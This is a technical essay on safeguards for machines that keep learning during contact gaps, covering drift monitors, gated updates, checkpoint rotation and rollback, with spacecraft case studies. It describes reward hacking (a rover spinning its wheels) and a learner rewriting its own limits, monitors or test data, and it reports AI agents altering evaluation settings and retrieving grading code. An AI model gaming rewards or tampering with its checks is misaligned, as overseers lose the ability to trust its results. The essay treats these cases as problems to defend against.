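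Limiting how fast the reference can change does not solve the problem. Alcarria and colleagues built an anomaly detector that retrains each month on only the previous month's telemetry, and they allowed its alarm threshold to move by at most 5% a month. This prevents sudden jumps, but the threshold could still rise by 80% in a year. The threshold also needs a limit on its total distance from an approved version, as a model's parameters do.

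A fixed reference detects slow drift but goes out of date. As parts wear and seasons change, the monitor may raise alarms about expected conditions. This matters less during a single gap, since the reference only has to last until the next contact, when operators can review recent data and approve a new one. They should also keep the original, because otherwise a slow fault could pass through a series of approvals, each covering only a small change.

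Running a monitor with a fixed reference alongside one with an adapting reference gives more information than running either alone. If only the fixed monitor raises an alarm, the change was probably gradual, whereas alarms from both suggest it was probably sudden. If the adapting monitor raises an alarm as conditions return to normal, the fixed one should not.

### What happens on real spacecraft telemetry

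*European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) is the largest public test of such detectors in space. It uses 17.5 years of data from two of the agency's missions, with about 1.55 billion data points. Engineers labelled 844 events, most of which were rare normal events, such as planned manoeuvres, resets and calibrations, rather than faults. The second mission had 613 of these and only 31 anomalies, so even if a detector correctly found every unusual event, less than 5% of its detections would be anomalies.

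The researchers measured recall, the share of events detected, and precision, the share of alarms that correspond to real events, with a penalty for flagging long normal periods. On all the signals from the first mission, the detectors that could run found between 76% and 97% of events, but their precision was 5% at best and often below 0.1%, even though rare normal events counted as correct detections. One detector had a precision of 99.9% on a subset of six signals and 5% on the full set. The two sets contained different events, but a comparison on the same signals confirmed that training on more signals made this detector less precise.

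*Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with ECOD, a simple method that flags unusually high or low values. Its precision fell from 60% on six signals to 8% on the full set. A neural network trained on labelled events reached 83% precision and 63% recall on the full set. A new spacecraft has no such labels, and examples of past faults may not help detect a new fault.

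Alcarria and colleagues did better without labels. Their monthly retrained detector reached 85% precision on the first mission but missed 59% of the events. On the second, it reached 72% precision and missed 38%. They also chose a different type of model for each mission after analysing the complete data sets, which nobody would have at launch. On the first mission, each monthly retraining took about 17 minutes and used nearly eight gigabytes of memory on an ordinary processor, which would be a heavy demand on many spacecraft computers.

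These results come from recorded telemetry, and the satellites were not adaptive systems. Alcarria and colleagues' detector learned, but it did not control anything. An adaptive vehicle could be harder to monitor, because its learning would change the telemetry even when nothing was wrong.

### From an alarm to a response

Because so many alarms are false, a machine should not stop work at every one. Designers can match the response to the likely problem and to how much harm a mistake would do.

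| Alarm | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One signal passes a low threshold | Noise, or the start of a change | Log it and save the surrounding data |
| Inputs are unfamiliar but estimated accuracy is steady | New conditions that the model can handle | Keep learning within the change envelope, and save examples for people to label |
| Estimated accuracy falls, or models disagree more | The model may be failing | Narrow its authority to act, and pause learning if the alarm persists |
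| Commands no longer produce the expected motion | The vehicle has changed | Tighten the safety limits and compensate within approved bounds |
| The current model does worse than the approved one on stored labelled examples | Learning has damaged the model | Halt learning and consider a rollback |

The same CUSUM can be used for several rows. It might trigger logging at a threshold of 5, since two unnecessary log entries per gap hardly matter. It might pause learning at a threshold of 10.4, which would happen by mistake about once in 100 gaps.

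Unfamiliar inputs alone are a poor reason to halt learning, because designers often make a machine adaptive so that it can cope with them. Worse results on stored labelled examples are a better reason, but a model can reasonably lose some accuracy on old examples in order to perform better in current conditions. For example, a vehicle that has learned to steer with a bent fin may do worse on examples recorded before the fin bent. Designers therefore have to decide before departure which old abilities the model must keep.

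*Request-and-Reverify* (2018) proposes a two-stage method for cases where labels are expensive. The first stage looks for signs of drift using few labels, and the second requests more labels only if the first finds such signs. A machine out of contact could save the suspicious examples and send them first when the link opens. People could then confirm or dismiss the alarm by labelling a few dozen pictures instead of thousands. If several things have changed, operators could use the method in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) to estimate how much performance each repair would recover, which could help them decide what to fix during a short contact.

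If a fault must be handled before contact resumes, the system can switch models itself. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes a simulated aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line of a runway. If the network performs poorly, a monitor switches to a second one that tests have shown to work better in those conditions. If neither is good enough, it switches to a verified backup, as in the Simplex architecture. The monitor could rely on earlier tests because both networks were frozen, whereas a model that had been learning for a week would have no test record for its current state.

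Any response to drift comes after a delay. A vehicle that updates its model every ten minutes would make about 21 updates before a CUSUM with a threshold of 10.4 detected a shift of one standard deviation, and some of those updates might have used bad data. Some drift will never raise an alarm, so permission to learn should expire on schedule even when no monitor has detected a problem.

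## Controlling what the machine learns on board

A model trained on one camera's pictures may fail on another's, which is one reason to let a machine keep learning after launch. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (Du, Del Prete and colleagues, 2025) describes a cloud detector trained on one satellite's pictures and tested on pictures from another, the Australian satellite Kanyini. Its accuracy fell by 48.2%, to about 40%. Retraining only the last part of the model on labelled Kanyini pictures raised accuracy to about 97%.

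The team did this work on the ground, where people could throw away a bad result. During a contact gap, onboard software has to reject bad updates, because an update can stay inside the change envelope and still do harm.

### A gated update procedure

In a gated procedure, the current model stays in use until a replacement has passed every check:

1. Select training data from what the machine has recorded.
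2. Obtain labels from a source more trustworthy than the model itself.
3. Fix which parameters may change, and by how much.
4. Train a copy and leave the working model alone.
5. Test the copy on labelled examples that played no part in its training.
6. Run the copy in shadow mode on live data.
7. Promote the copy to replace the working model, or discard it.

Labels are usually the hardest thing to get, because people can supply them only after a contact. Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2023), in *Fast model inference and training on-board of Satellites*, suggest some alternatives. An instrument can carry a sample whose correct reading is already known, a satellite can photograph a place whose state is on record, or another satellite with a better instrument can supply the label.

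Training can also strain the machine's power system. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a CubeSat that trained an image model in space. When the team rehearsed this on a ground copy, the computer lost power after about 30 seconds because training drew short spikes of current that the power system could not supply. An earlier stress test had used more power on average but produced no such spikes, so it did not reveal the problem. The engineers fixed the problem by running the computer in a 15-watt mode instead of a 20-watt one.

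The test examples should come from different places or days than the training examples, since two pictures taken a second apart are nearly identical. Bonham-Carter and colleagues planned such a test for Persistence, a satellite whose models their company would retrain on Earth. They divide the data into blocks for successive periods of the mission, train on the earlier blocks and test on the next one. A model has to reach 70% accuracy and run on representative hardware before the flight team can use it.

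A single pass mark can mislead when one class is much more common than the others. If three-quarters of the pictures are cloudy, a model that labels everything cloudy scores 75%, so each class needs its own pass mark. Repeated attempts also give useless updates more chances to pass by luck. Suppose each has a 5% chance. A vehicle that trains a new copy every ten minutes would test 432 copies during a 72-hour gap in contact, and if all were useless, about 22 would pass. Designers can allow fewer attempts, or keep a second test set for copies that pass the first.

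Shadow mode then shows where the copy and the working model differ on current data. If they sort pictures into two classes, one is right whenever they disagree, so people need to label only the disagreements. If the two were equally good, the copy would be right in at least 20 of 30 disagreements only about 5% of the time. For a model that steers, shadow mode has the same weakness as a test on recorded data, because the copy's commands have no effect.

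### Forgetting earlier skills

Training on new data can erase old skills because the old and new skills depend on the same parameters. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, and its error is (θ − 1)² over ridges and (θ − 3)² over flat seabed. Engineers set θ to 1 before departure. Three days of training over flat seabed move it to 3, and the error over ridges rises from 0 to 4.

If half the training examples are old ones from ridges, training settles at 2, with an error of 1 on each kind of ground. Real models have many more parameters and can often do better than this compromise. In De Canio and colleagues' experiment with satellite telemetry, mixing in older data removed most or all of the damage. The machine therefore has to carry some old training data for each skill it must keep.

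Freezing most of the model also helps, since the frozen layers keep what they have learned. But the last layer turns their output into an answer, so updating that layer alone can still change the model's answer on every picture.

### Models that train on their own outputs

A machine without trustworthy labels can treat its own outputs as labels. Researchers call these pseudo-labels, and they use them in test-time adaptation, in which a model keeps updating on unlabelled data while in use. Many methods keep two copies of the model. The "teacher" labels each picture, the "student" trains to match it, and the teacher's parameters then move slightly towards the student's:

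θ_teacher ← βθ_teacher + (1 − β)θ_student

In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested this with β at 0.999 on a standard set of distorted photographs, and then on the same set repeated 20 times. They compared it with a teacher that never changes. The table gives average accuracy for one of the training methods they tried.

| Method | One pass | 20 passes |
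|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Teacher follows the student | 27.3% | 7.9% |
| Teacher stays fixed | 28.8% | 31.3% |

The moving teacher looks like a clear improvement on the short test but does far worse than no adaptation over the longer run. The student learns the teacher's mistakes, and updating the teacher from the student then makes the teacher's next labels worse. After n updates, the original parameters' direct share of the teacher is βⁿ. For a vehicle that updates every ten minutes, that share would be 65% after a 72-hour gap and 13% after two weeks.

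Updating the teacher more slowly only delays the decline. With β at 0.9999, one method did better than the fixed teacher over 20 passes but much worse over 100. Designers therefore have to test a self-training method for at least as many updates as it will make between contacts. The fixed teacher is safer, but its student still misclassified more than two-thirds of the photographs.

An uneven mix of classes makes collapse more likely. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that one method collapsed in four of eight runs when the mix kept shifting and the model adapted quickly, but in none of three runs at a gentler setting. A vehicle that crosses flat seabed for days collects a very uneven mix.

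One remedy is to return the model to its original parameters at regular intervals. *RDumb* (2023) found that this simple rule outperformed the more elaborate methods of the time, all of which collapsed in some settings and performed worse than a model that never adapted. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes choosing when to reset and how much of the model to reset. These results come from tests on collections of photographs, and neither study used the model's outputs to steer a vehicle.

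### High rewards for the wrong behaviour

A machine that learns by reinforcement can often raise its reward without doing the task. Suppose a rover earns reward for distance and measures distance by counting wheel turns. Spinning its wheels in loose sand earns as much as driving, with less risk of hitting a rock. Training would then favour spinning in sand, and the rover would dig itself in while its reward rose.

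Testing the updated policy with the same wheel counter would not catch this. The test has to measure the result another way, for example by comparing pictures of landmarks before and after the drive. Penalizing a model for triggering the safety checker can keep it from depending on the checker, but the model can also avoid the penalty by never moving the vehicle. Long simulated missions before departure can expose some of these loopholes.

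### SpIRIT's ten training images

*Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite*, by Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues, describes a small satellite that retrained part of its cloud detector in orbit, using pictures from its own cameras. SpIRIT could send down about 1 MB a day and receive about 100 KB, and its instruments shared both allowances. A full picture was 6 to 7 MB, about a week of downlink. The model had about 2.5 million parameters, so at four bytes each, a new version would have taken about 100 days to upload. The team left the full pictures on board and sent up only labels.

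The satellite collected 128 usable pictures. It ran its original model on them in seven batches over several weeks, and sent down each picture's time, location and raw score. On Earth, the team looked up the cloud cover at 36 points around each location in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. They labelled a picture cloudy if the average cover was above 20%. Where cover varied too much from point to point, a person judged a 500 KB thumbnail instead. Weather data supplied 101 labels and people supplied 27. The final labels were 95 cloudy and 33 clear.

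The original model was barely better than chance. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cloudy picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one, was 0.555, compared with 0.5 for chance. Moving the threshold between "clear" and "cloudy" could improve the model's answers somewhat, but it wouldn't change the order of the scores, which only training could improve.

Each training run could use only ten pictures. The team chose the ten with the largest gap between the model's adjusted score and the cloud cover in the weather data. All ten were clear pictures that the model had classified as cloudy.

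The selection rule probably made this one-sided choice inevitable. In a later sample of 20 pictures, 17 had adjusted scores within 0.02 of 0.685. If a model gives nearly every picture a score of about 0.7, a cloudless sky produces a gap of 0.7 and a fully overcast one a gap of only 0.3, so the clearest skies always rank highest. A quota for each class would have avoided this. The rule also tends to select mislabeled pictures, because a cloudy picture mislabeled "clear" produces a large gap too.

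SpIRIT then went through the ten pictures five times, making 50 small updates, all to the model's last layer.

### The audit on 20 images

The team compared the original and retrained models on the same 20 pictures, none of which it had used for training. Seventeen were cloudy and three were clear. They reported the F1 score, which combines missed clouds and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

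TP is the number of cloudy pictures that the model classifies correctly, FP the number of clear ones it classifies as cloudy, and FN the number of cloudy ones it classifies as clear. The first three rows of the table are the team's results. The last two show what simple rules would have scored on the same pictures.

| Method | Classified as cloudy | Cloudy pictures right | Clear pictures right | F1 |
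|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3 | 1 of 17 | 1 of 3 | 0.10 |
| Original model, threshold adjusted | 9 | 7 of 17 | 1 of 3 | 0.54 |
| Retrained model | 18 | 17 of 17 | 2 of 3 | 0.97 |
| Always "cloudy" | 20 | 17 of 17 | 0 of 3 | 0.92 |
| Original model, every answer reversed | 17 | 16 of 17 | 2 of 3 | 0.94 |

F1 rose from 0.10 to 0.97, but a program that ignored the pictures and always answered "cloudy" would have scored 0.92. The retrained model got only one more clear picture right than the original. Joukhadar and colleagues resampled the 20 results to see how much F1 might vary, and the 95% range began at 0.919, exactly the score for always answering "cloudy". They also showed that F1 stayed above 0.90 at almost any threshold. This is weak evidence for the model, because always answering "cloudy" scores 0.92 at every threshold.

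The retrained model probably recognized some clear skies. If it had assigned its two "clear" answers at random, both would have fallen on clear pictures only about 1.6% of the time. Its AUC on this batch was 0.794, against 0.284 for the original, but the range for the new figure was 0.41 to 1.00, which includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The original model also did much worse on these 20 pictures than on the full 128, which makes the improvement look larger. Sixteen of the 20 labels came from weather data, as did most labels in the full collection, so a consistent error in that source would not show up in the audit.

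Training only on pictures labelled "clear" should normally push scores towards "clear", yet the number of pictures the model classified as cloudy rose from 3 to 18. Joukhadar and colleagues don't explain this. The cause may be that some layers kept running averages of their inputs, which can shift during training even when the parameters are frozen. An unexplained change of this size is a good reason to hold an update back, even when its score is high.

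The team had planned to run the retrained model on all 118 pictures outside the training set. After the first 20, faults forced the spacecraft into end-of-life operations, and the team could no longer reach the onboard computer reliably. Only three of those 20 pictures were clear, and the model classified two of them correctly. At 95% confidence, that result is consistent with a true success rate on clear pictures anywhere from 9% to 99%. The 98 untested pictures included another 20 clear ones. If the model had been tested on 14 clear pictures and classified them all correctly, the team could have concluded that its success rate was at least 80%.

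An audit that takes many contacts may never finish, so operators should decide in advance how much evidence an update needs and keep the old model in use until they have it. They should treat missing results as a failure. They can put the most informative tests first. The team would have learned much more about the update from a first batch of ten clear and ten cloudy pictures than from 17 cloudy and three clear ones.

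### Other models retrained for orbit

*In-orbit demonstration of a re-trainable machine learning payload for processing optical imagery* (Mateo-Garcia, Veitch-Michaelis and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier demonstration in which the training took place on Earth. The team used a satellite launched by D-Orbit in June 2021. Their flood-mapping model, trained on pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, produced mostly noise on pictures from the D-Orbit satellite's simple camera. They downloaded four of those pictures, marked water, land and cloud by hand, and trained new models. To test them, they trained on three pictures and tested on the fourth, repeating this until each picture had been the test picture once. The network they then sent up was small, with about 260,000 parameters, because each upload packet had to stay under 500 KB.

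Růžička and colleagues did the training in orbit, on another D-Orbit satellite, which was launched in January 2022 according to ESA Φ-lab's *World breakthrough in onboard AI model training presented by Φ-lab at IGARSS*. A frozen network reduced each small piece of a picture to 128 numbers, and the satellite trained a 129-parameter classifier to detect clouds from those numbers. One pass through the training data took less than a tenth of a second, and the classifier's F1 was 0.956. The experiment showed that a satellite could run the training, but it did not show that the satellite could adapt to its own camera, because the 1,305 training pieces were ready-labelled Sentinel-2 data. The researchers describe the cloud task as only a demonstration.

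They believed theirs was the first model trained on board a satellite, but Labrèche, Evans and colleagues (2022) had already reported training fault-detection models on the European satellite OPS-SAT, in *OPS-SAT Spacecraft Autonomy with TensorFlow Lite, Unsupervised Learning, and Online Machine Learning*. The models were meant to help protect a camera lens from sunlight, and one reached 89% accuracy averaged over the two classes.

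Lupu and colleagues came closest to using onboard training for control. In August and December 2025, their CubeSat trained a model to outline the Moon in thermal images, using 40 images it had taken and labels from Earth. It held back a fifth of the images for testing, and the overlap between predicted and true outlines exceeded 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The satellite then used the model, with its parameters fixed, to turn towards the Moon.

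The early attempts overshot the target, with average errors of 168 to 580 pixels. The team had accidentally doubled the size of each correction, and delayed pictures made the overshooting worse. After they fixed these faults, the average errors in the last two runs were 7 and 14 pixels. The held-back pictures could not have revealed the problem, because it lay in how the satellite used the model's output.

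| Demonstration | Training pictures | Where training took place | What operators sent up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mateo-Garcia and colleagues | 4 from the satellite's own camera | Earth | New parameters |
| Růžička and colleagues | 1,305 pieces from other satellites | Orbit | No new labels, as the data was already labelled |
| Joukhadar and colleagues | 10 from the satellite's own cameras | Orbit | 10 labels |
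| Lupu and colleagues | 40 from the satellite's own camera, including test pictures | Orbit | 172 KB of labels, where new parameters would have taken 6.5 MB |

In all four, people approved the labels and training happened in short, planned sessions. Continual learning in space has less evidence behind it. ESA's *BOLERO* describes a project, completed in July 2025, that developed continual learning for communications satellites. It covered telemetry faults, the aiming of radio beams and the routing of data between satellites. The researchers tested their methods in simulation with artificial data and measured the methods' performance on two types of computer. An earlier project page, ESA's *BOLERO On-Board Continual Learning for SatCom Systems*, notes that engineers often cannot change a model's parameters on existing onboard processors without recompiling the model for the hardware. Some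 satellites may therefore be unable to keep learning even if their operators approve.

### Keeping the learner away from its own tests

A training program needs write access only to the file that holds its trial copy. Wider access can defeat the safeguards around the program.

| If the learner can write to | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Its safety limits or change envelope | An update passes because the limit has moved |
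| Its monitors | The record of normal behaviour changes along with the model, so a decline raises no alarm |
| Its test data | Wrong labels replace correct ones, and a bad copy passes |
| Its checkpoints | A bad model overwrites the good one, and the machine has nothing to go back to |

An ordinary bug can cause any of these. For example, a program that frees storage by deleting the oldest files would delete the approved checkpoint first. A learner that searches for higher scores may also get them by changing the test, if that is easier than improving the model. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 five of its AI agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code on the company's own research computers (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

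The learner should not be able to read the test data either, or it could train on the answers. A separate program can store the test, score each copy and return only a pass or a fail. Another can install the copies that pass. Only operator commands should be able to change the limits, the test or the approved checkpoint.

Lupu and colleagues' satellite had some of this separation. Experiments ran in containers (closed-off software environments) with limited access to files. A separate flight computer controlled power to the experimental computer, which was usually on for less than an hour at a time. The flight computer also kept a read-only copy of its own basic software. Containers share an operating system with everything else on the same computer, so a flaw in that system could let a program escape its container. Storing the limits and checkpoints on a separate computer gives stronger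 protection.

Operators can check from Earth that the protected files have not changed. The flight computer can calculate a 32-byte fingerprint of each file and include it in the telemetry. If even one bit changes, whether through a bug or radiation, the fingerprint will almost certainly differ from the one on record.

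## Returning to an earlier version

When an update goes bad during a contact gap, the machine can often recover by rolling back to an earlier checkpoint of its model or software. Engineers have done this with ordinary flight software for decades. The best-documented cases, on the Mars rovers Spirit and Curiosity and on Voyager 1, all involved fixed software, so they apply to learning machines only by analogy.

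### Two banks and a trial start

A computer starts by running a bootloader, a small program that finds the main software, checks it and hands over control. MCUboot's *Bootloader* documents one for small embedded processors. It divides the memory into two banks, one for the working version and one for its replacement. An update takes five steps:

1. The machine writes the new version into the spare bank and leaves the working one alone.
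2. The bootloader calculates the new version's fingerprint and compares it with the one supplied in the file. It can also check a digital signature, which shows who approved the file.
3. The bootloader swaps the two versions and starts the new one on trial.
4. The new version tests itself and, if it passes, writes an "OK" mark in memory.
5. At the next restart, the bootloader looks for the mark. If it is missing, the bootloader swaps the old version back.

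The old version returns by default, so a new version that crashes immediately cannot block the recovery. But the swap back happens only at a restart, and if the new version freezes, the computer may never restart. A watchdog timer deals with this by restarting the computer unless healthy software keeps resetting the timer. MCUboot also records its progress through each swap, so it can finish the swap if the power fails halfway.

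Two bad updates in a row could pass their trials and leave no good version in either bank. Designers can guard against this by keeping the original version as a third copy in memory that the flight software cannot overwrite.

MCUboot can block the installation of older versions. This stops an attacker from bringing back a version with a known weakness, but it can also prevent a legitimate rollback. The check can use a counter that is separate from the version number. If engineers raise the counter only when they fix a security flaw, the machine can still return to any version made since the last such fix.

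### How Curiosity changes its software

Curiosity's engineers go through more stages, as Holloway, Denison and colleagues describe in *Six Years and 184 Tickets*. The rover has four memory zones in two groups of two, and each zone can store one complete version. It starts from the first zone of the selected group and tries the second if that fails. Only a command from Earth can select the other group. For a release called R13, approved in September 2022, the team planned to:

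1. save R13 in one zone of the unused group and the current version in the other;
2. load R13 into temporary memory and restart from there;
3. select the group that contains both versions, so that the rover tries R13 first and the old version second;
4. replace the old version in that group with a second copy of R13.

The second stage lets engineers try the new version before they commit to it, like starting a computer from a CD without installing anything. The Planetary Society's *Curiosity sol 4* (2012) made this comparison about an earlier update.

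Trials of new software need time because some faults appear only after hours of running. *Curiosity performs warm reset* (Agle, 2013) reports that the rover restarted unexpectedly in November 2013, about four and a half hours after engineers had temporarily loaded new software. A self-test in the first few minutes would have given no warning of the restart.

The team makes most small fixes with "hot patches", which change only the copy of the software in temporary memory. The rover has to apply them again at every start, and it skips them when it starts in safe mode, so a bad patch cannot prevent recovery. By October 2022 it had installed 13 such patches more than 57,000 times. The Viking 1 lander had no such protection, and its mission ended when a patch permanently overwrote software it needed to communicate with Earth.

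An adaptive machine could store what it learns in the same way, as a small file that the software adds to a frozen model at each startup. With low-rank adaptation, a layer's weights go from W + BA back to W if the machine starts without loading the file.

### What a checkpoint has to contain

Restoring even ordinary software can disrupt its settings. R13 changed the layout of some settings, which would return to their default values the first time the rover used R13. Holloway and colleagues describe the defaults as safe, but the team still had to change many of them to keep the rover's existing abilities. A learned model depends on more than its software and settings, and all of these parts have to come from the same version.

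| Part | What happens if it comes from another version |
|---|---|
| Parameters (weights) | Layers that did not train together may give meaningless outputs |
| Input scaling | The model misreads its sensors |
| Thresholds | The same score leads to a different decision |
| Optimiser state | Training carries on in the direction of the bad updates |
| Stored training data | The restored model learns the same mistake again |
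| Calibration | The model receives distorted measurements |

Input scaling converts each reading into its distance from an average, divided by the typical spread. Suppose an old model was trained with an average height of 50 metres and a spread of 20, and the latest one uses 30 and 10. If the vehicle is 40 metres above the seabed, the latest scaling gives (40 − 30) / 10 = 1. The old model treats a value of 1 as 50 + 20 = 70 metres, so the vehicle steers as if it had 30 metres more room than it does.

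The optimiser state is the training program's memory of recent updates. Many programs step along a running total of slopes instead of the latest slope alone:

v ← 0.9v + ∇L, then θ ← θ − ηv

If a rollback restores the model's parameters θ but leaves the momentum v at the steady value it reached during bad training, the old momentum moves the restored model as far as nine more bad updates would, even if the gradient on the new data is zero.

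A complete checkpoint takes up a lot of space. A model of ten million parameters needs 40 megabytes, and a common type of optimiser stores two more numbers for each parameter, which brings the total to 120 megabytes before any training data. Spirit's main file system held 224 megabytes. Storing only the parameters that the change envelope allows to vary would save most of this space.

Designers can list the fingerprints of all the parts in one file and have the bootloader reject any set that does not match. MCUboot makes a similar check when one piece of software depends on another.

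Some information must stay current when the model returns to an earlier version. The machine needs its present position and battery charge rather than the values from eight days ago. If it has tightened a safety limit because its thrusters weakened, the tighter limit must stay. The timers on its permissions must also keep running, or the rollback would extend those permissions.

### Curiosity's change of computer in 2013

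Curiosity has two main computers, A and B. On 27 February 2013 it was running on A when errors in a flash memory chip caused several programs to hang, and the computer failed to shut down for its usual battery recharge. The watchdog timers should have restarted it, but NASA's *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly* reports that something kept resetting them. The rover could have run out of power within three to six days.

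Engineers bypassed the flight software and commanded Curiosity to switch to computer B within 16 hours of the first error message. In JPL's *Computer Swap on Curiosity Rover* (2013), the project manager explains that they wanted a "standard state" from which to restore normal work. The rover entered safe mode, as they expected. They later added an extra watchdog that limits how long the computer can stay on, even if the software appears healthy.

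Computer B was not ready to take over at once. Engineers had to tell it the positions of the rover's arm and mast (Universe Today's *Curiosity Rover Recovering From Computer Glitch*). Herkenhoff, in *Sol 205 Update On Curiosity*, expected that loading all the settings would take a week. Each computer also has its own navigation cameras, and B's point in slightly different directions as the temperature changes. More than four months after the switch, according to Herkenhoff's *Sol 335 Update On Curiosity*, the team was still limiting drives to about 40 metres while it prepared to test the driving software with a new model of that shift. Engineers would need to take the same care when restoring an old learned model to a vehicle whose cameras had moved or aged.

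The backup also shared some of the weaknesses of the computer it replaced, because it ran the same software and used the same type of flash memory. The switch came only 35 days before a conjunction that would stop commands for 25 Martian days. On 16 March a separate software problem put the rover into safe mode again, but it was back to full science by 25 March (JPL's *Curiosity Resumes Science Investigations* (2013)). By then engineers had isolated the bad memory and made computer A available as a backup, with half its former storage.

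### Which checkpoints to keep

Suppose a machine has been learning for several weeks and updates its model once a day. On day 3 of a contact gap, it makes its first bad update. A monitor raises the alarm on day 7, just after that day's update. The last good version, from day 2, is then five days old.

| Copies kept | Days they come from | Good copies |
|---|---|---|
| The last three | 5, 6 and 7 | None |
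| About 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 days old, plus the original | 6, 5, 3, −1, −9 and departure | The two oldest copies and the original |

Returning to the eight-day-old copy discards three good updates along with the five bad ones. If the machine had departed on day 0, the two oldest copies would not exist yet, and only the original would be good.

A copy that is four days old today will be five days old tomorrow, so five files cannot stay at exactly these ages. A rotation comes close enough. The machine counts the days since departure and overwrites one file a day:

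| File | Days on which the machine overwrites it |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on |
| B | 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on |
| C | 4, 12, 20, 28 and so on |
| D | 8, 24, 40, 56 and so on |
| E | 16, 32, 48, 64 and so on |

From day 16 onwards, one of the five files is always between 8 and 15 days old. Each extra file doubles those ages, so a long history takes little storage.

The stored history must exceed the longest plausible detection delay:

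age of the oldest good copy > time for signs to appear + wait for contact + review

Onboard alarms may take hours or days to detect drift, and they miss some drift entirely, so designers should plan for a fault that only people will notice. With a two-week contact gap, a slow fault might take one gap to become visible and another to reach the operators, who then need two days to review it, for a total of 30 days. Seven files would be enough, because once the rotation is full, one of them is always at least 32 days old. The original version covers anything slower, but restoring it erases everything the machine has learned.

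The system should stop overwriting stored copies at the first serious alarm. Otherwise it could erase its last good copy while still diagnosing the fault. Monitors also misjudge when a change began, so software should test the stored copies on labelled examples, newest first, and restore the first one that passes.

Frequent swaps wear out flash memory. MCUboot gives the example of a chip that can withstand 10,000 erasures. With a 150-kilobyte program and a 4-kilobyte workspace for swapping, the chip lasts for about 267 updates. That would take nearly nine months at one update a day, but less than two days at one every ten minutes. A model that updates every ten minutes should learn in temporary memory and save a copy to flash once a day.

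### Triggers and probation

A rollback can be a mistake too, so designers have to decide which events may start one and what may act on them.

| Trigger | What starts the rollback | Where the machine returns to |
|---|---|---|
| A fingerprint does not match | The bootloader | The other bank, or the original if both fail |
| The watchdog expires during a trial | The bootloader | The last confirmed version |
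| The model does worse on stored labelled examples | A supervisor program separate from the learner | The newest copy that passes the test |
| A second rollback within one contact gap | The supervisor | The original, with learning switched off |
| People find a harmful change | An operator's command | Any version they name |

The last route has to work even when the flight software fails. Curiosity's engineers could switch computers because the hardware responded directly to their command.

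MCUboot lets a new version mark itself "OK" after a self-test, which is reasonable for ordinary programs because their worst failures often happen at startup. A model that has learned to drive too close to ledges will start normally and pass the self-test, so a separate program should run the tests and mark the version "OK".

After promotion, a new version needs a probation period with narrower authority. If a fault appears at random about once a day, a trial of four and a half hours will miss it 83% of the time. Catching 95% of such faults takes 72 hours. But three days over flat seabed reveal little about how the model handles ridges, so designers should track the conditions the model has operated in as well as the hours.

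A long probation conflicts with daily updates because the model will change again before the first version passes. Designers can delay the next update until that version passes, or they can treat several days' updates as one version and accept that a rollback removes them all.

Operators could confirm each version themselves, but then a missed contact would undo a good update. One compromise is to let the onboard tests confirm a version for use until the next contact, when operators decide whether it becomes the new approved checkpoint.

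### Spirit and faults that every copy shares

On 21 January 2004, Spirit stopped sending normal data after 18 days on Mars. Its bootloader was designed to alternate between two copies of the software at each restart, which helps if one copy is damaged. In this case both copies were fine, but the file system they both read had a problem, as Reeves and Neilson explain in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*.

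The rover used commercial file software that kept a record in working memory of every file, including deleted ones. Two wrong settings let the record grow until it filled the free memory, and then suspended the program that was trying to write a file. A health check detected the suspended program and restarted the computer. After each restart, the software read the same file system, filled its memory and triggered another restart. The Planetary Society's *Spirit is "In Recovery"* reports more than 125 restarts. The fault also blocked the nightly shutdown, so the batteries drained until a protective circuit disconnected them.

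Two features of the design saved the rover. When the software failed during startup, it waited 15 minutes before each of the first two restarts and an hour before the third, then repeated the pattern. Engineers could send commands during the waits, though some were lost when a restart interrupted them. They could also send a command, which the hardware processed itself, to put the software in a "crippled mode" where it ignored the flash memory and built an empty file system in working memory.

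This gave them control, but the setting disappeared whenever the power went off, so they had to send it again each morning. They later deleted thousands of old files and decided to erase the flash memory completely. They first copied the flight software into working memory, then erased the flash a small piece at a time, checking both stored copies of the software after each piece. Science resumed on day 33. The new software they sent in April could enter crippled mode by itself after repeated restarts.

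A learning machine could fall into the same kind of loop if all its checkpoints shared one store of training data. Each restored model would train on the same corrupted examples and fail in the same way. Engineers can avoid this with a start mode that ignores everything the machine has learned or recorded since departure.

Identical backups can also fail together. NASA's *Anomalous Flight Conditions May Trigger Common-Mode Failures in Highly Redundant Systems* (2007) warns that a solar flare could have corrupted all of the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's duplicate file systems at once. The spacecraft might have needed those files to restart its computer or enter safe mode. Designers can reduce the danger by keeping the original on a different type of memory, and by having the machine occasionally load each checkpoint as a test without giving the checkpoint control.

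### Voyager 1 and memory that no longer works

Voyager 1's engineers could not simply reload the missing code in 2024, because the memory chip that had held it was dead. At first they could not find the damage. The project manager explains in Scientific American's *Voyager 1's Immortal Interstellar Requiem* that the team would normally ask for a copy of the memory and reset the wrong bit, but the fault had made the probe's data unreadable. In early March they sent a "poke" command that prompted the computer to send its memory contents, according to NASA (2024). They used those contents to find the corrupted part.

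No single free space was large enough for the affected code, so the engineers divided it into sections and stored them in different places. They adjusted the sections to work together and updated every reference to their old addresses. On 18 April, they first moved the part that packages engineering data, so they could check the probe's health before moving the rest. The reply two days later confirmed that the move had worked.

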